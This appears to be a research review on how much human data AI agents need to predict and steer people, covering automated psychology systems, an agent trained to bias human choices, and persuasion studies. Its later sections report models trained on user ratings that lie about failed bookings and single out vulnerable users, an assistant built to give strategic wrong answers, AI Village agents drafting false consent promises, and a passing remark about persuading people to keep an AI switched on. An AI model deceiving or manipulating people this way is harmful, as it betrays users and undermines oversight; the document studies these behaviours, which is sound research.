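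In 1978, Solomonoff proved a version for data that involve chance, as human behaviour seems to. The error in each prediction is now the gap between the predictor's probability and the true one. If you square every error and add up the squares for ever, the total is on average no more than

½ × ln 2 × K, or about 0.35K,

where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the true probabilities. If K is 20 bits, the total is about 7. A prediction of 50% when the truth is 70% adds 0.04, so the predictor can be that far out about 170 times. This nearly matches the earlier figure for a million theories, because both sums depend on how quickly evidence builds up when the answers split 70 to 30.

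The bound requires only that some program could generate the data, so nobody has to think of the right theory beforehand. But it doesn't give a usable estimate of how long learning would take, because nobody knows K for a human being and no computer can run the predictor. Running it would mean working out what every possible program eventually does.

Zheng and Meister offer two loose upper limits on the information in a person's brain. If every base in the human genome controlled a separate feature of the brain, the genome would supply about 6 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who took in information as fast as a memory champion, day and night for a hundred years, would add about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. A program for that person would need more than the combined 36 billion bits, since it would also have to contain the rules by which a genome grows into a brain. Even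 if K were only 36 billion bits, the bound would allow over a trillion predictions that are wrong by ten percentage points, which would take about 40,000 years at one prediction a second.

This is an upper limit on error, so it doesn't rule out learning most of what matters in an afternoon. A program that captures only the useful regularities could also be much shorter. For example, the parameters of the small model CORE would fit in a megabyte or two. But CORE doesn't predict people perfectly, and nobody knows how much longer the program would have to be for each further improvement.

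The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur. An agent could predict someone almost perfectly for a year and then fail on the day she loses her job, because nothing earlier had tested that part of its model. The number of early errors depends partly on the programming language the agent uses to measure program length, so a poor choice of language is one way to start with a bad prior.

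### Choosing the next trial

An agent with a limited list of theories can calculate which trial to run next. The *expected information gain* of a trial is how many bits of uncertainty about which theory is right the agent expects the result to remove. It equals the agent's uncertainty about the response, minus the average uncertainty it would have if it knew the right theory. So the best trial is one whose result the agent can't predict now but could predict if it knew the right theory. The agent would learn little from asking people whether they'd like free money, because it already knows the answer, or from asking them to toss a coin, because knowing their psychology wouldn't help it predict the result.

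Psychologists have used this method to measure *delay discounting*, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula says that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where k is higher for more impatient people. Suppose an agent thinks that someone's k is either 0.01 or 0.1, with equal probability. To her, £100 in thirty days is worth about £77 today if k is 0.01 and £25 if k is 0.1. If the agent offers her £10 today instead, it learns nothing, because she'll wait for the £100 either way. If it offers £50, she'll take it only if her k is 0.1, so her choice gives the agent one full bit of information, provided she follows the formula consistently. The agent can then repeat the calculation with more finely spaced values of k.

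*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 58 students, 35 patients with substance use disorders and 808 online workers, using choices between imaginary sums of money. A computer selected each question by its expected information gain. The researchers measured each person's k twice in a session and checked how closely the two results agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They report agreement of 0.95 or higher within 10 to 20 questions, which took no more than a minute or two. That range is slightly too low for the students' first visit, when they needed 24 questions, though they needed only 8 on their second.

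With the adaptive method, the students' results reached a lower standard, 0.9, after seven questions on the first visit. A conventional method, which adjusts the immediate amount by a fixed rule, had not reached it after 42. By the end of that visit, the uncertainty in a student's k was typically about 13% with the adaptive method and about 50% with the conventional one. The online workers answered only 20 questions in a less controlled setting. Their results were less precise, but the two measurements still agreed at 0.965.

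The students came back a month later, and their new results agreed with the old ones at only about 0.8. Agreement levelled off within ten questions. Perhaps people's patience changes over a month or depends on their mood that day. In either case, more questions on the first day wouldn't help, so the agent would have to measure them again.

Close agreement also doesn't prove that the formula is right, because a wrong formula can give the same wrong answer twice. Ahn and colleagues chose the formula beforehand, so the computer had to find only k and a second number for how consistent the person was. If the plausible range of k is divided into a hundred steps, finding the right step takes less than seven bits, which 10 to 20 fairly reliable answers can supply. But the range can also be wrong. The researchers first capped k at 0.1, then raised the cap to 1 after fifteen patients because some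 had reached it. Under the old cap, no set of questions could have correctly measured a patient whose k was above 0.1.

Finding the formula is much harder, although delay discounting is one of the best-studied topics in behavioural science. *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting* (Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues, 2016) used adaptive trials to choose among rival formulas, because researchers had not agreed on one. According to Chang, Pitt and Myung, in *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior*, many proposed formulas can't describe everything people do, partly because most assume that value changes with delay in one direction only. Those formulas don't fit someone who would rather have a treat next weekend than today.

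A computer can calculate expected information gain only for the theories it has been given or can generate, so it can't look for the trial that would separate them from a theory outside that set. The best questions for measuring k may also be bad at revealing that the formula is wrong, because the computer picks them on the assumption that the formula is right. An agent that wants to find new theories therefore has to use some trials on questions that are uninformative according to its current theories.

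### How much can one person reveal?

Even an agent that chooses its trials perfectly has to wait for people to respond. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

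Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. When someone types, their choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it and whether they blink don't.

The results are similar for very different tasks. People who memorise strings of binary digits in competitions manage about 5 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took in about 12 while inspecting the cube, and a champion at memorising the order of a deck of cards took in about 18. Professional players of the video game StarCraft produce about 10. Zheng and Meister's list also has reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39, so the figure of 10 is only a rough average of rates that differ about tenfold. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025), which compares animal communication with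 human language, gives 39 bits per second if one counts the sounds but about 13 if one counts the words.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, an interview with both researchers, Meister says that slow fingers or a slow tongue can't be the main thing holding people back, because people take in information about as slowly as they put it out. The champion with the cube, for example, spent roughly as long inspecting it as solving it.

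Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest because it makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation uses 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, measured ten times a second, and assumes that every posture is equally likely at every moment. The true figure must be much lower, because someone sitting in a chair, for example, is nearly always in the same position as a tenth of a second earlier.

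At 10 bits per second, an agent would get 36,000 bits from an hour of conversation with one person. It would need more than a century of nonstop conversation to collect the 36 billion bits in Zheng and Meister's upper limits. An agent therefore couldn't extract everything a person knows and remembers by talking to them, though it would rarely need to.

Much of the information the agent collected would not be about the person. The typist's 10 bits per second are about the manuscript she is copying. If she makes no mistakes, an agent with its own copy could predict every keystroke and would learn nothing from seeing which keys she pressed.

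An observer can also learn from things that the measure leaves out. Zheng and Meister ignore whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds, because it makes no difference to the text. But the phone agent may infer from a long pause before "yes" that someone has doubts. Jiang notes that brain recordings might also pick up a word that a person is preparing to say, or an emotion that she hasn't reported. He also thinks that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible, since the existing estimates all come from behaviour. So 10 bits per second is a rough ceiling on what people deliberately express, and an agent with good sensors could observe more.

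Most experiments gather information far more slowly than Zheng and Meister's rate. In Ahn and colleagues' study, 20 questions took up to two minutes, or six seconds per answer. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so at that pace the study gathered less than 2% of Zheng and Meister's rate. The phone agent is even slower, because it records a single yes or no for a call that may last several minutes. It could learn much more from each call by also recording what people said before they answered.

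## Have AI systems learned psychology by running their own experiments?

AI systems have learned psychology this way on narrow questions. In 2026, two systems, AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog, designed experiments, ran them on people over the Internet and used the results to plan the next ones. Both produced theories that predicted people's choices better than the published theories they started with. AUTO-PSYCH used about 120 participants in each run, and AutoCog used 250. But researchers chose the questions, provided the platform and set the rules for the experiments, and the language models behind both systems had already been trained on a great deal of psychology.

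### Which sequence looks more random?

A fair coin is as likely to produce HTHTHTHT as HTTHHHTH, but the second looks more random to most people. Psychologists have proposed many explanations. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues at Stanford asked a group of AI agents, all using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to explain the effect. Participants see two sequences of up to eight flips and choose the one that looks more random.

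The system starts with four theories. Each is a simplified version of a published one, written as a short program that takes two sequences and gives the probability that someone will choose the one on the left:

- *Compressibility*: a sequence looks random if it has no short description, such as "HT four times".
- *Diagnosticity*: people judge how much likelier a fair coin is to produce the sequence than some more regular process.
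- *Window*: people check whether the longest run of heads or tails is typical of a fair coin, as seen through a short memory.
- *Prototype*: people have a typical random sequence in mind, and compare its share of heads and its rate of switching with those of the sequence in front of them.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. From the second round on, an agent proposes at least one new theory, first in plain English and then as a program.
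2. Another agent lists 100 to 300 pairs of sequences. The system ranks them by expected information gain and keeps about 32. HHHHHHHH against HTTHHHTH would rank low, because every theory predicts that people will choose the second.
3. A third agent builds the experiment from a fixed template, puts it online and recruits 40 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
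4. The system fits each theory to all the answers so far and scores it on how well it predicts answers left out of the fitting.
5. A critic agent proposes eight statistics that the leading theory might get wrong, such as how often people choose the sequence with more switches. It compares the real value of each with the values in data simulated from the theory.
6. An agent uses the significant mismatches to revise the theory or propose a different one.

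Steps 4 to 6 form an inner loop, which runs twice in each round and needs no new participants. The best theory it finds joins the list for the next round. Eight tests at the 5% level will often flag a mismatch by chance, even if the theory is perfect. This does little harm because a revision must predict the answers better to become the leading theory.

### What AUTO-PSYCH found

Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole process with people three times, with three rounds per run, and collected about 11,000 trials. Participants took three and a half minutes on average and received $1 each. Collecting the data took between 25 and 48 minutes per round, so less than two and a half hours for a full run.

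No theory could predict the results perfectly, because 40 people are too few to show exactly how popular each sequence is. The researchers checked how well one half of the data agreed with the other to estimate how much of the variation between pairs was predictable. The table gives the share of that predictable variation each theory explained across all three runs.

| Theory | Origin | Explainable variance |
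|---|---|---|
| Prototype, with a new penalty for distance | Run 1 | 83% |
| Evidence added up flip by flip | Run 2 | 81% |
| Evidence added up by runs of heads or tails | Run 2 | 79% |
| Diagnosticity, with a penalty for perfect balance | Run 3 | 73% |
| Diagnosticity | Literature | 70% |
| Prototype | Literature | 64% |
| Compressibility | Literature | 40% |
| Window | Literature | 39% |

The best theory beat the best one from the literature by 13 points, a real but modest gain. Its typical error in predicting how many people would choose a sequence was 13 percentage points, compared with 15 for the published theory. It kept its lead when the researchers tested it on the other two runs. But the starting theories were simplified versions of published ones, and the originals might have done better. Run 3 produced a modified version of the diagnosticity theory, with the added assumption that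 an exactly equal number of heads and tails looks artificial, and it only just beat the original.

The new theories were also fairly conservative. Run 1 kept the prototype and changed how quickly the penalty grows as a sequence departs from it. In run 2's theory, each flip or run of flips adds some evidence of randomness, which counts for less if the sequence is far from a prototype. Run 3's theory has no prototype, so the winning theories differ about what people are doing, although the typical difference between any two theories' predictions was at most nine percentage points. Behaviour can still distinguish these explanations, since the combined data favour run 1's theory over run 3's by a wide margin. Run 3 may simply not have produced a good enough version of the prototype theory.

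Each run used about 3,800 trials, more than 20 times the theoretical minimum of 170 for picking one theory out of a million with 30% noise. One reason is that AUTO-PSYCH chose all the pairs for a round at once and showed everybody the same ones, so it couldn't use each answer to choose the next question. Another is that it had to invent its theories and fit their parameters. AUTO-PSYCH chose pairs by expected information gain in all three human runs, so we can't tell from them how much worse it would have done with random pairs.

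### Choosing between two products

A second system, AutoCog, worked on a task in which participants choose between two products based on expert ratings, the kind of task Binz and colleagues had analysed with Centaur. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AutoCog tests two theories against each other. For each theory, an agent designs an experiment that its own theory should predict well and the other should predict badly. The system simulates the results under both theories and looks for a design that could tell them apart with 25 participants. After running both experiments, it revises or replaces the theory that did worse.

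A run had five of these cycles, with ten experiments and 250 people in total, who each made about 96 choices and received $0.80. In the first run, the experts could only rate a product as good or bad. The typical error in predicting how many people would choose a product fell from about 30 percentage points after the first cycle to about 10 after the fifth. Jagadish and colleagues then tested the winning theory on a study from over a decade earlier. Its error was about 19 points, which was lower than the best established theory's 23 but about twice its error on AutoCog's own experiments.

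The theory was that people give more weight to more accurate experts, but how much more varies from person to person. At one extreme, people count every expert equally, and at the other they follow only the best one. Binz and colleagues had reached a similar model with a different method, but they published it after Gemini's training data cutoff, so AutoCog probably didn't copy it.

In the second run, the experts gave numerical ratings. AutoCog's new theory was that an extra point matters more at the low end of the scale, so going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 4 to 5. The researchers registered three predictions in advance and tested them on 150 new people. When one product had a one-point lead at the low end and the other had a one-point lead at the high end, people chose the product with the low-end lead 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if all points counted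 equally. On trials where the new theory and an older one predicted different choices, people's choices matched the new theory more often, and this held for each of three older theories.

The remaining prediction was that people's preferences would weaken if all the ratings went up by the same amount. The share choosing the expected product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. This prediction therefore has only weak support, while the other two have good support.

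Jagadish and colleagues call the result a new fact about how people decide, but note that it resembles a central idea of prospect theory, a famous account of how people value gains and losses. Gemini's training data almost certainly covered prospect theory, so AutoCog may have applied a familiar idea to a task where nobody had tested it. That would still be useful, and human psychologists often make progress this way.

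Researchers also played a larger part in this discovery than in the rest of the run. AutoCog finished with two theories that fitted equally well, this one and the theory that people treat each rating as either good enough or not. The researchers chose between them by looking at graphs of the predictions. They also designed the follow-up study themselves, and it didn't include trials designed to tell the two theories apart.

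### Minds unlike ours

A language model with prior assumptions about how people behave might propose the same theories regardless of the data. Both teams checked for this by replacing the human participants with simulated ones that followed a known rule.

Prystawski and colleagues first removed one of the four starting theories and used it to generate the answers. AUTO-PSYCH ended up closer to the missing theory than any of the other three were. They then invented four "alien" minds. One judged sequences more random if they had more heads, and another if they had fewer. The third judged sequences more random if they had long runs of the same result, and the fourth if they had a large imbalance between heads and tails. Real people tend to judge runs the opposite way, finding sequences with more switches more random. AUTO-PSYCH was more accurate on the aliens than on the human theories, perhaps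 because the alien rules were simpler.

Without its inner loop, AUTO-PSYCH still designed experiments and collected answers, but it had no critic to find where the leading theory was wrong. It still sometimes beat the starting theories, but much less reliably. How much an agent learns from the same number of trials therefore depends heavily on how it checks its theories between them.

AutoCog worked out four of the participants' more unusual strategies within five cycles, including always repeating the previous answer. Two others took 20 cycles. One was to rely only on the least accurate expert, and the other was usually to choose the opposite of what most of the standard theories predicted. Designing its own experiments helped AutoCog most when the participants were unusual. With random experiments, it recovered a standard strategy in all three attempts but never recovered the strategy of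 repeating answers. With experiments it designed itself, it recovered both every time.

AutoCog matched behaviour better than it identified the mechanism behind it. With no noise, the better of its two final theories made predictions statistically indistinguishable from those of the true strategy. A separate language model rated how closely the mechanisms of both final theories matched the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average score was 0.70. The score fell to 0.53 when coin tosses replaced three quarters of the answers.

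These tests are good evidence that a language model can abandon its expectations when the data contradict them, but much weaker evidence about an agent that starts with no assumptions about people. The alien minds judged sequences by features like the number of heads, which people already have words for and which the researchers had already calculated for the system. "More heads looks more random" is an odd theory, but it is short and easy to think of. An agent without human assumptions would instead be studying ordinary people, and it wouldn't know which features of the world they notice.

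*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case because its system contains no language model. The system trains many small neural networks to predict a participant's choices, with penalties that push them to use few internal variables. It keeps several that predict well, searches for the experiment on which their predictions differ most, runs it, and trains new networks on the enlarged data. Starting from two random experiments, it learned how two simulated participants chose between options with changing rewards. It needed one-fifth to one-tenth as many experiments as when it chose them at random. It also identified which quantities the participants tracked and how these affected one another.

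So a system can discover a simple mechanism without having read any psychology. But the simulated participants were standard learning algorithms with only a few variables, which is the kind of mechanism the networks are biased towards. Éltető and colleagues point out that using the wrong set of models to choose experiments can be worse than choosing at random, because the models can lead to experiments on irrelevant questions. The set is much more likely to lack the right model for a human being than for one of these algorithms. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) also used simulated data, for three theories of how people sort things into categories, so its results don't settle whether the approach works with people.

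### Three studies from one dataset

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of more than 50 AI agents, which were given two tasks and a questionnaire for studying people. One task measured how precisely people remember what they see, the other measured how well they rotate objects in their minds, and the questionnaire asked how vivid their mental images are. The agents chose what to investigate, planned the analyses, wrote the code and drafted three papers. Explore Science, the company that owns the system, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

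Each study took about 17 hours of processing, half of it on data analysis, and cost about $114 in computing. Paying the participants cost about $4,500. The agents recruited 288 people, 277 of whom provided usable data, and all three studies used the same dataset.

The main results were null. People with more precise visual memories were not noticeably better at mental rotation or at spatial reasoning more broadly, and people with more vivid imagery did not carry over more from one trial to the next. The third study had only about half of the 566 participants the system had calculated it needed, which weakens its evidence against a relationship.

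In the first study, the data partially supported only two of the system's five registered hypotheses and didn't support the other three. Wehr and colleagues argue that this shows the system wasn't distorting its results to fit its expectations. The result also suggests that the models hadn't learned from the literature how these abilities are related, so the data were worth collecting.

The scientists who reviewed the papers praised the statistics and the checks on data quality but were more critical of the theory. One paper applied a framework for visual memory to unrelated tasks, another misdescribed a debate in the field, and two drew conclusions that the data didn't support. The reviewers noted that human researchers often make these mistakes too. An agent that makes them could still predict people well but would be more likely to choose the wrong next experiment.

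This system therefore shows that AI agents could do most of the work of a psychology study in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that they could learn through repeated experiments. It collected data from people only once, so no result changed what later participants saw. Most of its questions were also about how abilities correlate across people, which requires measuring people more than intervening on them.

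### What people supplied

Researchers solved most of the practical problems before any of these systems tested a participant. For AUTO-PSYCH, they wrote the instructions and the template, and obtained approval from Stanford's ethics board. Software added a consent form to the start of every experiment, and the agent was instructed not to write its own. AutoCog could choose the ratings and the accuracy of the experts, but not the type of task. It put its experiments online using *AutoRA* (Musslick et al., 2024), existing software for automating research. Wehr and colleagues supplied ready-made tasks, obtained ethical approval and launched the study by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants.

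The questions were narrow as well. Participants chose between two sequences or two products, or completed standard tests. In the two 2026 studies, they were paid a few dollars or less. They knew they were in a study, and nothing important depended on their answers. None of the systems tried to change what people wanted or did outside the experiment, and none built a model of one person over weeks. A system that had learned that people dislike long runs of heads would still have much to learn about how to get someone to keep it switched on.

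The AI Village is a public project in which language models with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Its organisers asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to design, run and write up an experiment on people, as Tekofsky describes in *Research Robots*. The models decided to study what makes people trust recommendations from an AI. They recruited 39 participants in 30 hours of work spread over two weeks, but forgot to include the experimental condition, so they had run a survey instead of an experiment.

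AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline with an AI-written summary that may contain errors, gives more detail. The agents had calculated that they needed 126 people. They asked participants for the last digit of their birth year in order to assign them to one of 18 conditions, but never made the assignments. Several websites blocked their attempts to recruit, some with CAPTCHAs. They also emailed more than 25 professors, with almost no success. Much of this was ordinary incompetence by models from 2025. AUTO-PSYCH had no such trouble a year later, but it had a template and a Prolific account, and it remains unclear how well a newer model would do without them.

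The agents also planned to promise participants money, confidentiality and approval from an ethics board, none of which they had. Tekofsky reports that the organisers stepped in because they were worried about misleading people. GPT-5 separately drafted a survey with false promises of payment and ethical review but never sent it. The models were probably copying the usual wording of consent forms without intending to deceive. Participants would still have been misled if people had not been watching and told the agents to reconsider.

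## How much human data does it take to learn to steer people?

AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog only had to predict what people would choose. An agent that tries to change what people do also needs a strategy, which it has to practise on people or a model of them. For short, simple tasks, records of a few hundred people can be enough. In a 2020 experiment, an agent that had practised on a model built from records of 484 other people led participants to choose one of two options 70% of the time, although both options offered the same number of rewards. Political opinions are harder to change. A response model built from 56,283 real conversations made AI systems only about 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points more persuasive.

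### Practising on people or on a model of them

The phone agent learned by calling people and counting how many said yes. This is *direct learning*, or improving a strategy by trial and error on real people. Testing an idea, even a bad one, takes at least one call. In *model-based learning*, the agent or its designers first collect data on how people respond and fit a response model to it. The agent then improves its strategy against the model, which takes computing time but no more calls. The drawback is distribution shift, because the agent may find a strategy that works on the model but not on people.

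Direct learning is practical when there are few options. Kasy and Sautmann used about 10,000 phone numbers to compare six ways of placing a call. But steering somebody often takes a series of actions, and the number of possible series grows very quickly with length. An agent that has to place 25 rewards on each of two options over 100 turns has about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, which is too many to test one at a time.

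### An agent that practised on a copy

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used that reward-placing task and two others to test model-based learning on people. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a response model to records of people doing the task in the ordinary way. The model is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far and uses it to predict the person's next action.
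2. Train an agent against this model by reinforcement learning. The agent controls part of the task, such as which choices earn a reward, and it scores points when the model does what the agent's objective requires. The response model stays fixed during this step.
3. Test the agent on new people. In two of the tasks, the response model runs alongside and follows each person's actions, so the agent always has an up-to-date summary of her history.

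Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues took the first step in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), fitting such networks to 101 people, two thirds of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that the networks they fitted to people had only three to ten units. They kept the networks small partly to limit errors from distribution shift.

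In the choice task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would earn a reward if chosen. Its objective was to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it couldn't simply reward people only for choosing that one.

The second task tested whether people could stop themselves from responding. They saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up 10%. The agent controlled only the order of the shapes and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no information about how the person was doing.

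The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to send to the agent. The amount tripled on the way, and the agent chose how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to earn as much as it could and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People in the training data | Their responses (approximate) | New people tested | Result |
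|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 484 | 48,000 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for equal choice |
| Stopping a response | 770 | 270,000 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, highest earnings | 232 | 2,300 | 209 | The agent earned more than with random repayments |
| Trust game, equal earnings | The same 232 | 2,300 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments |

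More data didn't go with more influence. The agent in the second task had by far the most data, but it caused only about two extra errors in 350 responses. It could change only the order of the shapes, so it may not have been able to cause many more. The agents in the trust game had the least data, about ten decisions per person. But people generally invested more after getting more back, and this pattern is strong enough to show up in a simple average. How much data an agent needs seems to depend on how strong a pattern it can use and how much of the situation it controls.

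The 50% baseline for the choice task is what we'd see if people divided their choices equally, as the equal numbers of rewards might suggest. It wasn't measured in a control group. The effect was weaker on people than on the response model, which chose the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because the test participants came from a different group than the people in the training data, but distribution shift could also have contributed. For cases where the first attempt fails, they propose collecting new data with the agent in place, refitting the model and training the agent again. They expect this to work in many cases but didn't test it.

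### Did it need facts about people?

The agent might have found a schedule of rewards that would sway anything that learns from rewards. If so, it would have needed very little human data, since it could have practised on any learning algorithm. To check, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second agent on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of how good each option is and adjusts it after every result. They then swapped the targets in simulation:

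| Agent trained on | Tested on a model of people | Tested on a model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| A model of people | 76% | 55% |
| A model of Q-learning | 58% | 74% |

The figures are the percentage of choices that went to the target. After the swap, the agent trained on a model of people kept about a fifth of its advantage over 50%, and the one trained on a model of Q-learning kept about a third. So most of the effect came from details of how people differ from a simple learner. The response model learned those details from the 484 people, so nobody had to identify them. The swaps were tests on models, so the 58% is only a prediction of how people would choose.

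The result also suggests that an agent starting with a plausible but wrong model of how people learn, such as Q-learning, would have some influence over them from the beginning but would need human data to gain most of the available influence.

### Would direct learning have been impossible?

Dezfouli and colleagues wrote that training the agent directly on people would be "unfeasible", because people take time to respond and the training needs many samples. For the choice task, they tested agents that had trained for 100,000 to 900,000 steps. If an agent needed 500,000 steps, and each step required one new human choice and took two seconds, training would take a million seconds, or about 12 days of one person choosing without a break. With 100 people choosing at once, it would take less than three hours, and with 1,000 people, about 17 minutes.

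At 100 choices per person, the agent would need 5,000 people, roughly ten times as many as the response model was based on. That is a lot for a university lab, but not for a company with a popular website. So "unfeasible" seems too strong, at least for quick choices between two squares.

But this calculation leaves out the search for good settings. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations and tested each at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated sessions at each stage. Doing this on people would have taken about 49 million choices, a thousand times as many as they used. Someone who had to practise on people would search more efficiently, but they wouldn't know in advance which settings to use.

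Using more people at once also gives the agent fewer chances to learn from complete sessions. With 1,000 people at a time, it would see only five groups, so it could learn how a whole session turned out only five times. The agent would also need new people throughout, because someone who has played the game several times may start to notice what the agent is doing. But learning methods can reuse old data, so the agent might need fewer than half a million new choices.

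Two seconds per trial is also realistic only for pressing a key. Half a million nine-minute conversations would take more than eight years one after another, or about three days with 1,000 people talking at once. Learning directly from conversations is therefore an option mainly for those who already have a large audience, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o partly on its users' ratings.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

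Researchers can also study what training on users' ratings might do without exposing real users to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. These users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about something risky, or an opinion on politics. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.

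Most of the experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In three of the four kinds of conversation, the same model also played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used 160 conversations per environment. The best-rated sixteenth, about ten conversations, became examples to imitate, and the worst-rated sixteenth became examples to avoid.

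Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged people in dangerous habits, told them that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. If "a few" means five, that is 800 conversations per environment. If each of the twelve topics in the conversations about personal problems counted as a separate environment, the total for those conversations would be 9,600. Both are small numbers for a commercial chatbot.

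At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to harmful replies, which is unrealistic for people who want help with a problem. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users vulnerable in this way. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved harmfully only towards them.

Training can find vulnerable users even though only about three would appear in 160 conversations. If the model happens to give one of them a harmful reply, the high rating can put that conversation among the ten to imitate. The same reply to anyone else gets a low rating and may end up among the ten to avoid. Over several rounds, the model learns to treat the two groups differently without being told to look for them.

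The model could also learn to target vulnerable users without an obvious sign of vulnerability. In one follow-up test, vulnerable users differed from the others only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to use that. In another, nothing in the opening situation distinguished the two groups, so the model had to rely on the conversation itself. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, which made them easier to find than if only 2% had been.

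The model learned much less about planning ahead. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than conversations of one or two steps. They blame the training method and expect better methods to make longer manipulation more effective. Dezfouli and colleagues trained agents that did plan over whole sessions, but those agents chose among a handful of actions, whereas a chatbot can say almost anything.

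Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how much. A model rated by a copy of itself may also learn that copy's quirks instead of anything about people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were artificial. For example, the booking system always failed, and users who followed harmful advice went on to have a good experience.

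Ratings were also unusually plentiful because every conversation got a score. About 20 of every 160 conversations became training examples. If only 1% of real users gave a rating, 20 ratings would take 2,000 conversations. Real ratings would be less consistent too, so the model might need many more of them. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can find a small vulnerable group, but it gives only a rough lower estimate of how many people that would take.

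Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the models had no information about individual evaluators, so they had to mislead evaluators in general.

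### An assistant that learned when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, tested a deceptive agent on 75 students who worked face to face in 25 teams of three. Each team answered 25 trivia questions with the agent as its AI assistant. After everyone had answered a question, the students discussed it and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points given to correct answers.

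For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score by choosing when to give a wrong answer. It couldn't lie every time, because the students would stop giving it points. It planned ahead using a model that predicted how the students would divide their points after each success or failure.

There were two versions of this model. The first took its formula from earlier research on trust. After s correct answers and f wrong ones, it puts a person's average trust in the assistant at

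(1 + as) / (2 + as + bf),

where a and b measure how strongly she reacts to successes and failures. If a and b are both 1, this is the phone agent's formula for estimating how often an opening works. The model then scales each student's trust so that it adds up to the points she has to give. The second version was a neural network, fitted to data from the game, that used recent answers to predict how people would divide their points.

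Twelve teams faced the assistant with the formula and thirteen faced the one with the network. Both groups scored lower than their first ten rounds would have predicted, but only the network's effect was statistically significant. The network also lowered scores significantly more than the formula did. This fits what Dezfouli and colleagues found, since a more accurate model of people again gave an agent more influence over them.

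The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the two assistants also differed in how far ahead they planned and what they were trying to maximise. The experiment also had no group in which the assistant lied at random. Even random lies will usually do some damage, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from understanding the students.

The students gave fewer and fewer points to answers from the assistant that used the network, but it had already lowered their scores. Musaffar and colleagues note that their method depends on everyone learning the right answer after each round. This feedback gives the assistant accurate data but also helps people catch the assistant. Outside a quiz, both would usually get less of it.

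The 25 teams produced a modest amount of human data, 1,875 divisions of points if every student made one in each round. But the assistant had only two possible actions, giving the right answer or a wrong one.

### What 56,283 conversations bought

Persuading someone in conversation gives an agent far more to choose from. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated how much they agreed with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after talking for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them of it. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

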